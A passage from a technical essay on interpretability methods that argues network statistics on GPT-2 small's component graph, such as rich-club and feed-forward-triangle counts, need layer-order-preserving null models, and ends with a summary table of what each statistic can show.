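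A null model that preserves each head's number of incoming and outgoing edges but ignores layer order would predict only 4.6 edges among the same heads. The strongest writers would then appear to have three times as many edges among them as expected, although we chose the edges at random. If the null model also preserves layer order, second-layer heads can take input only from first-layer heads, so the number of edges among these heads is always the same as in the real graph.

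Wang's released map of GPT-2 small would allow a proper test. Researchers could rank components by strength relative to others of the same type and layer, then compare the links among the top group with those in order-preserving random graphs. If the club still appeared, they could compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing matched random groups to see whether the model depends on it.

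### Three-node patterns

Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, describe network motifs as small patterns of links that occur significantly more often than expected. Three nodes can be connected by one-way and two-way edges in 13 different patterns. Only four are possible if every edge runs forwards:

- a chain, A→B→C
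- a fork, in which A feeds B and C
- a join, in which A and B feed C
- a feed-forward triangle, which is a chain with an extra edge from A to C.

Because of residual connections, every two-step chain in the eligible graph of GPT-2 small also has a direct edge from its first component to its last, forming a feed-forward triangle. The graph contains 526,684 of these triangles. Without residual connections it would contain none, so a large count is mainly evidence that the model has residual connections.

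A null model that ignores order can make triangles seem too common, even in a randomly thinned graph. In the idealised model with many evenly linked components, the original graph has 12.5% more feed-forward triangles than graphs made by swapping its links without regard to order, even though order is the original's only structure. The swapped graphs also contain about one three-node loop for every twelve feed-forward triangles, while the original has no such loops.

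Carstens (2013), in *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks*, found the same kind of error in practice. With ordinary swaps, patterns containing loops sometimes appeared as "anti-motifs" (patterns rarer than expected), even though they are impossible in an acyclic network. In the three real networks Carstens tested, however, the same patterns were more common than expected under every null model. Ignoring order doesn't always lead to false motifs, but order-preserving comparisons are available, and Carstens gives exact formulas for the expected counts.

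There don't seem to be any such motif counts for transformer component graphs either. The closest evidence is the high clustering of the Pythia circuits, but hubs could account for most of that clustering, and the measure doesn't distinguish between triangles with different functions.

The signs of the links might reveal more about what training built. In a feed-forward triangle, the direct route from A to C can reinforce or oppose the indirect route through B. With random signs, the routes would oppose each other in about half of the triangles, so a share far from half in a trained model would suggest that training favoured one type. κ is never negative, so this test would need signed effects, such as those measured between features in GPT-2 small.

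### What each statistic can show

In the table, "learned" means the statistic differs from its value in an untrained model. Only ablation can show whether the difference affects the model's behaviour.

| Statistic | Architectural baseline | Suitable null | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, κ | κ² averages 1/d for every eligible pair | Random rotation or untrained weights | Clearly learned, but often a small effect |
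| Layer separation | Median of 4 between heads in GPT-2 small | Eligible pairs, with one standard for all distances | Local banding is learned; the evidence for long range is weak |
| Communities | Q of about 0.27 for a random graph of the same size | Equal degrees, with order preserved | Q shows little; ablation supports the copying community |
| In- and out-strength | Early components have more readers, late ones more writers | Components of the same type and layer | Useful after correction; ablation supports some rankings |
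| Rich club | MLPs, embedding and output are all linked | Equal degrees, with order preserved | Apparently untested |
| Three-node motifs | Many feed-forward triangles, no loops | Equal degrees, with order preserved | Apparently untested; signs may reveal more than counts |
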